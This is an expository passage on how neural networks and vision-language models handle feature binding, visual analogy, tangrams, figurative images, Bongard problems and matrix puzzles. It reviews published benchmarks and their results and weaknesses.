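The network can avoid this by multiplying each part by its role before it adds. The outer product $r\otimes t$ is a table whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is $r_it_j$. Let $r=(1,0)$, $w=(0,1)$, $t=(1,0)$ and $b=(0,1)$. The codes for the road bridge, $A$, and the canal bridge, $B$, are then

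$$A=r\otimes t+w\otimes b=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\qquad B=w\otimes t+r\otimes b=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The rows stand for road and water, and the columns for top and bottom. To measure the overlap, multiply the tables entry by entry and add the results, which gives $0+0+0+0=0$. The same follows for longer lists from the rule $(u\otimes v)\cdot(p\otimes q)=(u\cdot p)(v\cdot q)$:

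$$A\cdot B=(r\cdot w)(t\cdot t)+(r\cdot r)(t\cdot b)+(w\cdot w)(b\cdot t)+(w\cdot r)(b\cdot b)$$

If road and water are orthogonal ($r\cdot w=0$), and top and bottom are too, every term is zero. The network can also recover what is on top by multiplying the table by $t$, since $At=r(t\cdot t)+w(b\cdot t)=r$.

Real networks rarely learn perfectly orthogonal lists. If all four lists have length 1, the roles are orthogonal and $r\cdot w=0.5$, the cosine between the two scenes is 0.5. A network can still tell them apart, though less clearly. The method also needs a large table, because 1,000 numbers for each part and 1,000 for each role make a million entries. Paul Smolensky proposed codes of this kind, called tensor products, in 1990.

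Cognitive scientists use the term "binding problem" for the task of keeping track of which features belong together. The problem also arises with colours and shapes, because a red square and a blue circle together have the same features as a blue square and a red circle.

### Captions made of the same words

*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) is a test built from such swaps. Each of its 400 examples has two pictures and two captions that use the same words in a different order, such as "the tree is in the shopping cart" and "the shopping cart is in the tree". A model that only added up the words would give both captions the same score for any picture.

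Call the matching pairs $(C_0,I_0)$ and $(C_1,I_1)$, and let $s(C,I)$ be a model's score for caption $C$ with picture $I$. The model passes the text test if each picture scores higher with its own caption:

$$s(C_0,I_0)>s(C_1,I_0)\quad\text{and}\quad s(C_1,I_1)>s(C_0,I_1)$$

It passes the image test if each caption scores higher with its own picture, and the group test if it passes both. The group test therefore requires both correct pairings to score higher than both wrong ones. There are six ways to choose which two of the four scores are highest, so random scores pass one time in six. The table shows the percentage of examples that people and three of the models passed.

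| | Text | Image | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89.50 | 88.50 | 85.50 |
| Random scores | 25.00 | 25.00 | 16.67 |
| VinVL | 37.75 | 17.75 | 14.50 |
| FLAVA | 32.25 | 20.50 | 14.25 |
| CLIP | 30.75 | 10.50 | 8.00 |

None of the models Thrush and colleagues tested did better than chance on the image or group test. A model can fall below chance by scoring one of the two pictures higher regardless of the caption. The team suspects this happened with pairs from the same photo series, on which most models had a group score of zero.

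Some of the examples also require skills other than binding. For instance, the caption "it starts with Z and ends with A" describes a zebra. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) cites an earlier finding that 19.5% of the examples require complex reasoning and 12.5% contain unusual text. But these examples can't explain the poor results. Even if the two groups didn't overlap and VinVL had failed every example in them, its group score on the remaining 68% would be only about 21%.

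ARO, a larger test that Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues introduced in 2023, pairs each picture with its true caption and altered versions, including some that swap the two sides of a relation and others that shuffle the words. But a model may be able to reject "the grass is eating the horse" without using the picture, because the sentence is implausible. Winoground prevents this because each of its captions is correct for one of two pictures, so a model that always chose the more plausible caption would get the other picture wrong. SugarCrepe, also from 2023, uses one picture per example, as ARO does, but its makers used a language model to write more fluent false captions and then filtered them to reduce clues in the text alone.

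Results on Winoground have since improved. According to *Test-Time Matching* (2025), the best earlier group score was 58.75, from GPT-4V with specially designed prompts. With a method called SimpleMatch, GPT-4.1 exceeded the human score of 85.5.

The comparison with people is uneven, because SimpleMatch considers both pictures and both captions together, while the people in the 2022 experiment saw one picture and one caption at a time. Suppose a model gives the correct pairs scores of 0.30 and 0.35, the first picture with the second caption 0.28, and the second picture with the first caption 0.34. The model fails the group test because the first caption scores higher with the wrong picture. But the correct pairs add up to 0.65 and the wrong ones to 0.62, so a method that compares the two totals gets the example right. Guessing would also succeed half the time, because there are only two ways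 to pair the pictures with the captions. Thrush and colleagues expected people to do substantially better if they could see all four items together.

Even so, a score above 85.5 is far higher than guessing between two pairings would produce, so GPT-4.1's scores contain a good deal of information about who does what to whom. There seems to be no published Winoground score for the leading models of late 2026.

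### Errors in search and counting

Binding errors may also explain why VLMs have trouble with crowded pictures. In *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on GPT-4V, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, using tasks from research on human vision.

In one task, the models had to say whether a picture contained a green circle among red circles. They were always right, even with 50 red circles. In another, they had to find a green L among red Ls and green Ts. Here the target's colour and shape both also appear on other objects, so a model has to detect which colour goes with which shape. Accuracy was about 90% with five objects and fell substantially as the number grew. The number of objects alone can't explain the drop, because it had no effect on the first task.

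People show a similar pattern when they have to answer quickly. They may report a red square when the picture contains a green square and a red circle, an error psychologists call an illusory conjunction. With more time, people can look at one object after another.

The models also counted up to about five objects well but did much worse with six or more. They were most accurate when every object had its own colour and shape, and least accurate when all the objects were identical. Campbell and colleagues attribute this to interference between similar objects. But their prompt asked the models to describe each object before giving the total. Identical objects produce identical descriptions, which makes it easier to skip one or list it twice, and these listing errors may explain part of the result.

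For a more direct test, the team counted "feature triplets", such as a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle. A model that mixes up their features might report a yellow X. Descriptions contained more errors when a scene had more triplets, as the binding explanation predicts. However, the team measured errors by counting the edits needed to correct a description, which included omissions as well as mixed-up features.

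Campbell and colleagues also asked models which of two pairs of shapes had the same relations as a third pair, for example the same shape but different colours. GPT-4V was right 91% of the time when all the pairs were in one picture and 99% when each had its own picture. It listed every object's features correctly in 85% of the single pictures and 100% of the separate ones. Some apparent failures of reasoning may therefore come from misreading a crowded picture. This doesn't explain every failure, since Gemini listed all the features correctly in both conditions but solved only 56% and 60% of the analogies.

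The researchers conclude that binding errors suggest a model represents objects using reusable parts, which help it recognise new combinations. A network with a separate code for every combination, such as "red square" and "green circle", would have no separate features to mix up, but what it learned about red squares would not help it with red triangles. Later measurements of one VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, support the idea of reusable parts. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model's internal codes for objects that shared a colour or a shape were more alike than those for objects that shared neither.

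### How a model ties features to objects

Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, studied how a related model, Qwen2-VL-7B, internally distinguishes between objects. They showed it a grid of coloured shapes with a caption that described all but one of them, and had it complete the caption. In the middle layers, the model's internal state mainly reflected the position of the missing object. The object's colour and shape became prominent only in later layers. The model apparently determines the object's position first, then uses it to retrieve the colour and shape.

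To test this, the team swapped the position codes in the features of two objects without changing their colours. When they did this in the later layers and asked the model for the colour of one shape, it gave the colour of the other in 93% to 99% of cases.

The researchers made this swap by adding and subtracting lists of numbers, although adding parts and roles destroyed the information in the example of the two bridges. Addition works here because the model keeps a separate list for each patch of the picture. It can hold $r+t$ in the list for one patch and $w+b$ in the list for another, so the two stay distinct. The ambiguity arises only if the model then adds those lists together.

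Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, measured how much a network loses when it condenses a picture into one list. They made pictures from eight colours and eight shapes, each with 18 of the 64 possible combinations. If $O$ records which combinations are present and $Z$ is the network's representation, the share of the uncertainty about $O$ that $Z$ removes is

$$\beta=1-\frac{H(O\mid Z)}{H(O)}$$

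$H(O)$ is the uncertainty before seeing the representation, and $H(O\mid Z)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The team estimated $H(O\mid Z)$ by training small networks, called probes, to predict the combinations from $Z$. For DINOv2, a single list that summarises the whole picture removed 48.5% of the uncertainty, while the lists for all the patches removed 92.2%.

The summary also appears to store combinations as products. Huang and colleagues first subtracted the information a probe could get just from which colours and shapes were present. A linear probe, which multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results, recovered 0.8% of the remaining information. A quadratic probe, which can also multiply the numbers together, recovered 37.9%. This resembles the tables for the two bridges, in which the information lies in products of parts and roles.

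Image-text encoders such as CLIP compare a caption with a single summary of the picture, whereas VLMs normally receive the features of all the patches. This may be one reason the encoders did badly on Winoground and GPT-4.1 did much better, although these models differ in many other ways. A model may also fail to use information that its features contain, as with the angle of a rotated photograph.

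A model can have the patches and still get the binding wrong. In a 4×4 grid, Qwen2-VL-7B described the missing object correctly 79% of the time when the objects shared few features, but only 59% when they shared many. Its position codes were also weaker when the objects shared many features. When Assouel and colleagues replaced these weaker codes with average codes from the easier pictures, accuracy rose to 70%. Weak position codes therefore explain about half of the loss in this model, but the team doesn't know why shared features weaken them.

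### Pointing at one object at a time

If the difficulty comes from processing many objects at once, a model might do better by processing them one at a time. Haputhanthri and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B to search for a coloured letter among 50 letters. One answered immediately, while the other first wrote down the coordinates, shape and colour of one object after another.

The training pictures each contained at most one target. Both versions were almost perfect on new pictures with one target, but only the pointing version still did well with more than one. Extra targets should make a search easier, so the other version had probably learned some regularity in the training pictures rather than how to search.

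The team found the same contrast in counting. After training on pictures with at most 10 objects, the version that answered immediately fell to 0% on larger numbers, while the pointing version generalised well up to 15. This result is less convincing, because the first version's training included no answers above 10. The pointing version numbers the objects as it lists them, so the total is already in its text.

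Pointing seems to change how a model processes the picture. In Molmo, a VLM that its makers had trained to point, attention moved from object to object as the model wrote the coordinates. Replacing the attention for one object with that for another made the model more likely to write the second object's coordinates. However, Haputhanthri and colleagues trained their own models on computer-generated lists of coordinates, and they doubt that anyone could supply such lists for every kind of visual task.

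### If abc becomes abd

To tell the two bridges apart, a model has to notice a reversal that is already in the picture, but in some analogies the solver has to decide to make the reversal. Douglas Hofstadter invented puzzles about strings of letters to study this kind of reasoning, and he and Mitchell wrote a program called Copycat to solve them. In one puzzle, abc changes to abd, and the solver has to say what xyz changes to.

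The obvious rule is to replace the rightmost letter with its successor in the alphabet, but z has no successor. Treating the alphabet as a circle gives "xya", and always changing the last letter to d gives "xyd". The answer "wyz" comes from noticing that abc starts at the beginning of the alphabet and xyz finishes at the end. If a corresponds to z, then right corresponds to left and successor to predecessor. The rule becomes "replace the leftmost letter with its predecessor", which changes x to w.

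The correspondence is exact. Number the letters from 1 to 26, replace each number $k$ with $27-k$, and reverse the order of the string:

$$abc=(1,2,3)\mapsto(24,25,26)=xyz$$

$$abd=(1,2,4)\mapsto(23,25,26)=wyz$$

Rotating "68" by a half-turn to get "89" works the same way, except that the instructions specify the turn. In this puzzle, the solver has to discover that a reversal would help. The puzzle has no single correct answer. The case for "wyz" is that it preserves more of the original change, since in each string the letter furthest from the nearer end of the alphabet moves one step further from that end.

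Hofstadter calls such an exchange "conceptual slippage", in which a related concept takes over a role in the new situation. A slippage can occur on its own. For srqp, which runs backwards through the alphabet, changing only "successor" to "predecessor" gives "srqo", while changing only "rightmost" to "leftmost" gives "trqp". For ppqqrrss, "letter" can slip to "group of letters", giving "ppqqrrtt".

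Copycat contains a network of concepts in which the distance between two concepts can change during a run. Many small procedures look for relations and groups in the strings, and build or destroy possible correspondences between the strings. When the program finds an instance of a concept, that concept becomes active and triggers a search for more instances. A number called the temperature measures how well the current interpretation fits together. The worse the fit, the more randomly the procedures act.

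The program therefore revises its description of the strings while it compares them. Mitchell considers this essential to analogy, and criticises systems that start with a fixed description of each situation. But she acknowledges that people wrote Copycat's concept network by hand. The program illustrates how known concepts could adapt to a new situation, but not how a system would learn them or extract them from a photograph.

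### Letter strings and language models

In 2023, Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 did well on several kinds of analogy problem, including letter strings. Their report started a dispute over whether language models can solve such puzzles. Similar puzzles had been in print for decades, and a model could have learned common patterns from its training text, so critics changed the alphabet used in the puzzles.

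If an invented alphabet begins f, m, a, q, t, b, j, and fma changes to fmq, then qtb should change to qtj. The rule is still to replace the last letter with its successor, but the usual order of the alphabet no longer helps. *Response* (2023) found that GPT-3 was less accurate with a synthetic alphabet on otherwise simple problems, including sorting the letters and removing a redundant one. *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) compared people with GPT models on shuffled alphabets and on alphabets made of symbols. It also checked separately whether the models understood the altered order.

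In a reply to critics, *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) accepts that accuracy falls but attributes the fall to difficulty with counting. To find a letter's successor in an unfamiliar alphabet, a model has to locate the letter's position in a list, and language models are known to count poorly. GPT-4 solved the shuffled-alphabet problems about as well as people when it could write and run code to do the counting, but did significantly worse without code.

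The result with code is good evidence that GPT-4 could identify the rule, since a program can't compute the right answer if its instructions are wrong. It is less clear that counting explains the whole difficulty, because a solver can find the successor without counting when it is the next letter in a printed list. Applying "successor" to an unfamiliar order is also arguably part of what the test should measure, and the code does some of this for GPT-4.

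These experiments used GPT-3 and GPT-4, so they don't show how the models of 2026 would do. Shuffling the alphabet also tests something different from the xyz puzzle, because the solver applies the same rule to a new order, whereas answering "wyz" requires changing the rule itself.

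## Concepts built from unlikely objects, and pictures with figurative meaning

In the answer "wyz", the leftmost letter takes over the role that the rightmost letter had in abc. Photographs can call for a similar exchange. When someone lays out a maze in coffee beans, rows of beans take the role of walls, and when people play tic-tac-toe with hula hoops, the hoops take the role of the drawn grid. To interpret the maze, a model has to map the parts of the concept onto objects that normally mean something else:

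$$\text{walls}\mapsto\text{coffee beans}\qquad \text{entry and exit}\mapsto\text{coffee cups}$$

A model that describes the photograph as "coffee beans and cups" labels the objects correctly, but that description doesn't help answer a question about the way out of the maze. The beans form a maze only because they are arranged like its walls, in rows with passages between them. Similarly, the log serves as the deck of the log bridge.

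### Mazes, atoms and tables for two

Hsu, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes a Maze Look Like a Maze?*, built the Visual Abstractions Benchmark from photographs of this kind and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. It covers 12 concepts in four groups:

- strategic: tic-tac-toe, maze, treasure map
- scientific: solar system, atom, cell
- social: helping, deceiving, negotiating
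- domestic: table setting for two, guest bedroom, door decoration

The team chose 15 photographs from the web for each concept, 180 in total, and wrote three questions for each photograph, 540 in total. Five people answered every question, and their most common answer counts as correct.

Every question names the concept, with an opening such as "Imagine that the image represents a maze." The benchmark therefore measures how well a model interprets a picture once it knows what the picture stands for, not whether it can recognise the concept unaided. A model could answer all three questions about the coffee-bean maze and still report only beans and cups if nobody mentioned a maze, just as a model might find a hidden shape only after being told there is one.

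The table gives percentage accuracy when the models choose from listed answers. ViperGPT and VisProg write short programs that call other vision tools, and the rest are VLMs. The last row shows how often a randomly chosen annotator gave the most common answer.

| | All | Counting | Two-choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViperGPT | 26.0 | 19.1 | 42.6 | 14.1 |
| VisProg | 30.4 | 24.9 | 38.5 | 25.5 |
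| GPT-4o, without the picture | 39.7 | 30.0 | 51.0 | 33.5 |
| LLaVA | 41.5 | 34.4 | 55.2 | 32.1 |
| InstructBLIP | 43.7 | 32.2 | 53.8 | 39.2 |
| GPT-4o | 66.4 | 60.4 | 65.5 | 69.3 |
| One person | 84.6 | 81.6 | 83.3 | 86.8 |

LLaVA scored barely higher with the photographs than GPT-4o did without them, so LLaVA's score is weak evidence that it interpreted the photographs at all. GPT-4o clearly did use the photographs, which raised its accuracy by 36 percentage points on the open-ended questions but by only 14.5 on the two-choice questions, where a guess is right half the time.

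The human score is also well below 100%. People differed from the majority answer on about 15% of the questions, so some questions probably have no clear right answer.

The listed answers help a lot. When Hsu and colleagues removed them and had GPT-4 judge free answers against the correct ones, GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 36.7%. Some of that drop may come from reasonable answers that didn't match the annotators'. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores don't show how well 2026 VLMs interpret such pictures.

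### Matching one part at a time

The same team proposed a method called Deep Schema Grounding. A schema here lists a concept's parts and records which parts depend on which. For the coffee-bean maze, the method works as follows.

1. A language model, GPT-4, receives the word "maze" and one example of a schema, for the concept "academia". Its instructions ask for at most four parts, all of which could correspond to objects in an image. It lists a layout, walls, and an entry and exit, and marks the entry and exit as dependent on the layout.
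2. A VLM receives the photograph and a question about each part that depends on nothing else. It answers "rectangular" for the layout and "coffee beans" for the walls.
3. The VLM then receives the question about the entry and exit, which now mentions the rectangular layout. It answers "coffee cups".
4. The benchmark's own question comes last, with all the matches written into it. The VLM also has the photograph and the record of the earlier questions and answers.

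If $x$ is the photograph, $c$ the name of the concept and $\text{pa}(i)$ the parts that part $i$ depends on, the match for part $i$ is

$$z_i=\text{VLM}\big(x,\;c,\;z_{\text{pa}(i)}\big)$$

Neither model is trained for this task. The language model provides knowledge about mazes learned from text, and the VLM only has to answer a series of narrower questions about the picture.

The method raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 66.4% to 73.0%, and its accuracy on counting questions by 10 percentage points. Hsu and colleagues also added the method's components one by one.

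| What GPT-4o receives | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| The name of the concept | 66.4 |
| The schema as well, in a single question | 68.1 |
| A separate question about each part | 69.3 |
| The same questions in order of dependence | 70.1 |
| The record of those questions and answers as well | 73.0 |

The order of dependence, the most distinctive part of the method, added only 0.8 points, or about four questions out of 540. Keeping the record of the exchange added 2.9 points. Much of the benefit may therefore come from making the model examine the picture several times before it answers.

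The matches carry useful information even without the photograph. GPT-4o scored 52.2% with the matches and the question, compared with 39.7% with the question alone. It scored much higher with the photograph, so the matches leave out much of the information needed to answer the questions.

The schemas leave out some spatial information. A maze should have an open path from the entry to the exit, but the schema for "maze" doesn't include one, and Hsu and colleagues say that VLMs have trouble identifying such a path. The method can put a spatial relation into words, but the VLM still has to find it in the picture. Longer schemas didn't solve the problem. When the example schema had nine parts instead of three, GPT-4 produced longer lists and accuracy fell from 73.0% to 67.6%, probably because the VLM matched the more specific parts less reliably.

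The method also depends on the VLM's other abilities. It raised LLaVA's overall accuracy from 41.5% to 44.4% but left its counting score at 34.4%. With free-form answers instead of listed ones, GPT-4o's overall gain shrank to about one point, and its accuracy on two-choice questions fell from 55.2% to 49.5%.

The procedure is also limited because every question assumes that the photograph represents the concept. A VLM might answer "kerbs" when asked what the walls of the maze are, even if the photograph shows an ordinary car park. The benchmark gives little indication of how often this would happen, because the team chose only photographs that represent their concept faithfully. Adding photographs of objects that don't form a maze, such as the heap of beans, would test whether the model can reject a bad match.

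### Figures made of seven pieces

A tangram is a puzzle in which seven flat pieces (triangles, a square and a parallelogram) form a figure such as a dog or a dancer. Unlike coffee beans, the pieces are not everyday objects that a viewer might recognise instead of the figure. The figure is hard to recognise because it has no texture and its outline only roughly resembles the real thing.

Ji, Kojima and colleagues (2022), in *Abstract Visual Reasoning with Tangram Shapes*, collected 1,016 tangrams in a dataset called KiloGram. They asked people what each figure looked like as a whole, then had them group the pieces into parts and name those too, for 13,404 annotations in total. People often named the same figure differently. To measure this, the team took each word in a description and calculated the share of the other descriptions that lack it. Suppose three people call a figure "dog", "dog"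 and "running fox". Each "dog" is absent from one of the two other descriptions, which gives 0.5, while "running" and "fox" are absent from both, which gives 1. The average over the three descriptions is

$$\frac{0.5+0.5+1}{3}\approx 0.67$$

Across KiloGram the average was 0.91, and people agreed perfectly on only one figure, so it would make little sense to score a model on whether it produces the "right" name. Ji and colleagues instead gave each model a human-written description and had it choose the matching figure from ten. They tested two image-text encoders, CLIP and ViLT, before and after fine-tuning on other tangrams. In some versions, the description also named the parts, or each part had its own colour. The table gives percentage accuracy, where guessing would give 10%.

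| | CLIP | CLIP, fine-tuned | ViLT | ViLT, fine-tuned | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole figure named, black | 16.1 | 43.3 | 12.9 | 40.9 | 47.7 |
| Parts also named, black | 16.4 | 45.3 | 12.5 | 45.7 | 49.1 |
| Whole figure named, coloured | 15.9 | 40.8 | 11.7 | 41.0 | 49.5 |
| Parts also named, coloured | 15.0 | 45.4 | 10.7 | 75.2 | 63.0 |

People did poorly partly because the descriptions came from annotators who saw one figure at a time. If two of the ten figures look like birds, a participant can't tell from the word "bird" which one is meant. Some participants may also have paid little attention. In the version with named and coloured parts, participants fell into two groups, with average scores of about 52% and 84%. Fine-tuned ViLT scored higher than the average person but not the better group.

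ViLT's rise to 75.2% required both part names and colours. Each colour matched the position of a part's name in the description, so together they showed which pieces were the head and which were the tail. ViLT could then check whether the pieces suited the names. Unlike CLIP, ViLT processes the words and the picture together, which may be why it gained so much more from the same information.

### Later tangram tests

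*The Dawn of LMMs* (2023) reported that GPT-4V could pick out the tangram that best resembled a flying goose and suggest what others might depict, such as "dog or fox". The paper gave a single demonstration and did not measure accuracy.

Bingham (2026), in *TRACE*, tested six image-text encoders on descriptions from an earlier experiment in which one person described a tangram and a partner picked it out of twelve. He used the first message from each of 991 first-round trials. Guessing would give 8.3%, and people given only that message were right about 77% of the time. Two versions of OpenAI's CLIP scored 17.8% and 26.2%, and two versions trained on LAION scored about 15%. The base and large SigLIP models scored 31.9% and 39.5%.

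SigLIP also did well on the visual anagrams, which supports Bingham's suggestion that recognising tangrams depends on overall shape. But SigLIP differs from the CLIP models in its training objective, training data and patch size, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these differences. Adding words such as "a black tangram silhouette of" to the description lowered CLIP's accuracy by five or six points, so its poor scores aren't simply due to a missing hint about the style of picture.

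Bingham also built a system that searches the web for images matching the description and compares their shapes with the twelve tangrams, using older methods without learned image features. It scored 44.3%, about the same as the large SigLIP. He also reports 991 trials for this comparison, but the confidence intervals are as wide as about 165 trials would produce, so the result needs checking. The score also depends partly on the search engine, which connects a phrase like "lady facing right" with pictures of the appropriate outline.

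GPT-5 can succeed at a tangram game without giving the figures short names, as people do. In *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026) had two copies of the model play the game. One copy described a figure on a board of 20, and the other had to find it. The pairs succeeded in 95.0% of rounds, compared with 99.8% for pairs of people in an earlier experiment. People used names like "the batman", while GPT-5 wrote long geometric descriptions, such as "lime-green three-pronged crown sitting on a wide, low rectangle with a notch".

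The word "crown" in that description is figurative, but the colour and the notch might have been enough to identify the piece. The 95% result is therefore good evidence that GPT-5 can describe and find shapes, but weak evidence that it sees figures in them. Its preference for geometry doesn't show that it can't see figures, because the rules set no limit on message length. A better test of whether it can would use black pieces and allow only a two-word name. *TangramPuzzle* (2026) uses tangrams to test spatial reasoning rather than naming, so it is not a substitute for that test.

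### When the literal picture competes

A tangram of a dog has roughly a dog's outline, but a picture can also express a phrase without resembling anything the phrase mentions. A photograph of two rivals shaking hands, for example, might express "building bridges". *IRFL* (Yosef, Bitton and Shahaf, 2023) tests whether image-text encoders can match phrases to pictures of this kind. A model receives an idiom, metaphor or simile with four pictures, and must choose the one that best shows the figurative meaning. Some of the wrong pictures show things the phrase literally mentions. For "white hat", which can mean a hero or a well-meaning hacker, a photograph of a white hat would be one of these.

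The best encoder was right for 22% of idioms, compared with 25% for guessing and 97% for people. The best encoder scores were 30% for metaphors and 66% for similes that state the shared quality, such as "Her heart is hard as stone". People scored almost 100% on both.

Partly literal pictures accounted for 92% to 100% of the encoders' errors. When Yosef and colleagues replaced these pictures with random ones, the encoder that had scored 22% on idioms scored 67%. It could evidently connect many idioms with suitable pictures, but rated pictures higher if they contained an object from the phrase. The same encoder scored 56% when the correct picture also had a literal element, such as a person touching wood with crossed fingers for "touch wood".

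The encoders received each idiom's dictionary definition along with the idiom. Without the definition, the 67% fell to 38%. A definition turns much of the task back into literal matching, since a picture of a hero matches the word "hero". The team also found the pictures by searching the web for the definitions, and another image-text encoder selected those that matched the definitions best before people checked them, which strengthens this effect. The test with definitions is therefore a poor measure of whether an encoder can work out what an idiom means. The test without them is better, but an encoder may still have seen the idiom as a caption on similar pictures during training.

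### Answers available from the caption

*Understanding Figurative Meaning through Explainable Visual Entailment* (Saakyan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) introduces V-FLUTE, a dataset of 6,027 pairs of pictures and captions that involve metaphors, similes, idioms, sarcasm or humour. The model must decide whether the picture supports or contradicts the caption, then write an explanation. The main score is F1, which penalises both false alarms and misses. Random answers score 49.8 out of 100.

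The VLM LLaVA scored 72.8 after the team fine-tuned it on V-FLUTE, and 64.8 when they replaced every training picture with a white square. The text alone therefore accounts for about 15 of the 23 points by which the model beat random answers.

The way the team assembled the captions offers a likely reason. In the sarcastic part of the dataset, every contradicting caption is an original sarcastic remark, and every supporting caption is a sincere version that GPT-4 wrote. All the *New Yorker* cartoons have supporting captions. A model could learn to recognise both kinds of caption from their style. Together they make up 206 of the 723 test items, so a model that got all of these right and guessed on the rest would have an expected accuracy of

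$$\frac{206+\tfrac12\times 517}{723}\approx 64\%$$

These cues would be enough to produce a score close to the one without pictures, although nobody has shown that the model used them, and accuracy and F1 are different measures.

Requiring an explanation reduces the problem only a little. Saakyan and colleagues calculated a stricter score, which counts an answer as wrong unless its explanation is similar enough to a reference explanation. At their strictest setting, the model scored 47.1 with pictures and 39.4 without. It could often write an acceptable explanation of a picture it had never received, presumably because the caption already contains most of the idea. GPT-4, with five examples in its prompt, scored 69.4 on the ordinary measure and 49.8 on the strict one. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest, but the test with a white square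 would be just as useful for newer models.

*Blending Concepts* (2026), which tests image generators, describes a newer benchmark called ImageMet, in which VLMs write captions for visual metaphors and answer questions about them. *MetaphorStar* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to improve how models interpret metaphors in images. *A Computational Approach to Visual Metonymy* (2026) introduces ViMET, a set of 2,000 multiple-choice questions about the concept that a picture evokes by showing things associated with it, such as a gavel for justice. ViMET's pictures have no captions that could reveal the answer, but the listed options could still help. A language model also helped to design the pictures, so a VLM that has learned similar associations from text may find them easier to interpret than pictures by an artist with unusual ideas.

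Newly invented metaphors would be a harder test than idioms. Every idiom in IRFL came from a collection whose entries appear in at least two dictionaries, so a model's training data may include many explanations of each one.

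## Puzzles that ask for the rule behind a few pictures

In these artificial puzzles, the solver has to find a rule that fits a few example pictures, then state it or apply it to another picture. The pictures consist of dots, triangles or coloured squares, so solving the puzzles takes little knowledge of the world, and a program can generate new ones that no model has trained on. The puzzles therefore depend much less than idioms do on what a model may have learned beforehand. Finding the abstract rule should be the only hard part, whereas recognising a chain of ants as a bridge also takes some knowledge of ants.

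### A Bongard problem, step by step

Mikhail Bongard, a Soviet computer scientist, devised the best-known puzzles of this kind. A Bongard problem has twelve simple black-and-white drawings, six on the left and six on the right, and the solver has to say what distinguishes the two groups. In problem 6, for example, the drawings on the left are triangles and those on the right are quadrilaterals.

In problem 8, every shape in the left group sits towards the right of its frame, and every shape in the right group sits towards the left. This rule fits all twelve drawings. Someone might first guess that the shapes on the left are curved, but a single straight-edged shape on the left, or a curved one on the right, is enough to rule that out. Counterexamples also rule out a guess about symmetry.

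If $L$ and $R$ are the two groups, a rule $r$ solves the problem when

$$r(x)=1\ \text{for all } x\in L\quad\text{and}\quad r(x)=0\ \text{for all } x\in R$$

If an irrelevant property has an independent one-half chance of holding for each drawing, the chance that it fits all twelve is $(1/2)^{12}$, or 1 in 4,096. Twelve drawings therefore rule out nearly every wrong guess, but if a solver checked 100,000 such properties, about 24 would fit on average. Bongard's answer is the one people find natural, although the drawings alone don't exclude the other 24.

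In *Bongard in Wonderland*, Wüst, Woydt and colleagues (2024) gave Bongard's 100 original problems to eight VLMs. Averaged over three runs, o1 solved 43, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 31, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash 25 each. No model solved problem 8 in any attempt, and their answers mentioned distorted shapes, symmetry and curved lines. Twenty people worked through 99 of the problems. The best of them solved 68, and many solved at least 50. Spatial problems were among the hardest for the models. Each model solved under 25% of them, while the best people solved over 60%. On problems about geometrical concepts such as "convex" and "concave", o1 solved about 77% and people averaged 54%.

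Wüst and colleagues also told the models the rule and asked which side each drawing belonged on. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best, but it got all twelve drawings right on only 30 problems. This is a strict test, since a model that is right about each drawing 90% of the time will get all twelve right on about $0.9^{12}\approx 28\%$ of problems. In problem 16, the rule is whether a spiral turns clockwise or anticlockwise, and Claude and GPT-4o answered "clockwise" for almost every drawing. In problem 55, the rule is which side of a notch in a larger shape a small circle lies on. The models' answers depended strongly on whether the circle was on the left or right of the whole picture, so they apparently judged its position in the picture instead of its position relative to the notch.

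The model o1 solved 44 problems in at least two of three attempts, but it passed both this test and a third one, in which it could suggest several possible rules, on only 14 of them. Wüst and colleagues suggest that the models infer a likely rule from the whole set of drawings without checking it against each one. But Bongard's problems have been in print for over fifty years and their solutions are online, so a model could also state a memorised rule and then misapply it.

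### Matrix puzzles

Newly generated puzzles avoid the problem of remembered solutions. In a matrix puzzle, familiar from IQ tests, the solver sees rows of pictures with the last one missing and chooses the picture that completes the pattern. For *Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks*, Santoro, Barrett and colleagues (2018) wrote a program that builds such puzzles from relations and attributes. One relation is "progression", in which an attribute such as size or colour increases along the row.

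The program let the team at DeepMind decide exactly what a network would see in training. They could train it on progressions in the colour of lines, for example, and test it on progressions in the size of shapes. The best network scored just above 75% on new puzzles of the same kind as its training puzzles. It also did well when attribute values fell between those in training, and when familiar relations appeared in new combinations. It did much worse when the values lay outside the training range, such as when it was trained on dark objects and tested on light ones. Its score also fell when a familiar relation was applied to a new attribute.

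A progression follows the same rule whether the objects are light or dark. The network may have tied the rule to the values it trained on, or its early layers may have responded poorly to unfamiliar shades, as in the experiments with photographic negatives. A single accuracy score doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

The team also trained the network to name the relation and attribute behind each puzzle, which improved its generalisation. In the ordinary test, it chose the right answer 87% of the time when it named them correctly, and 32% when it didn't. This fits the idea that finding the rule leads to the answer, but the network would also be more likely to get both right on easy puzzles.

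Researchers initially overlooked a flaw in RAVEN, a matrix dataset from 2019, that let networks learn to solve it from the answer choices alone. Its generator made each wrong answer by changing one attribute of the right one. Suppose the choices are a large black square, a small black square, a large white square and a large black circle. "Large", "black" and "square" each appear three times, so the right answer is the large black square, whatever the rows above it contain. In *Unicode Analogies* (2023), Spratley, Ehinger and Miller noted that researchers had published without knowing that networks were exploiting biases of this kind.

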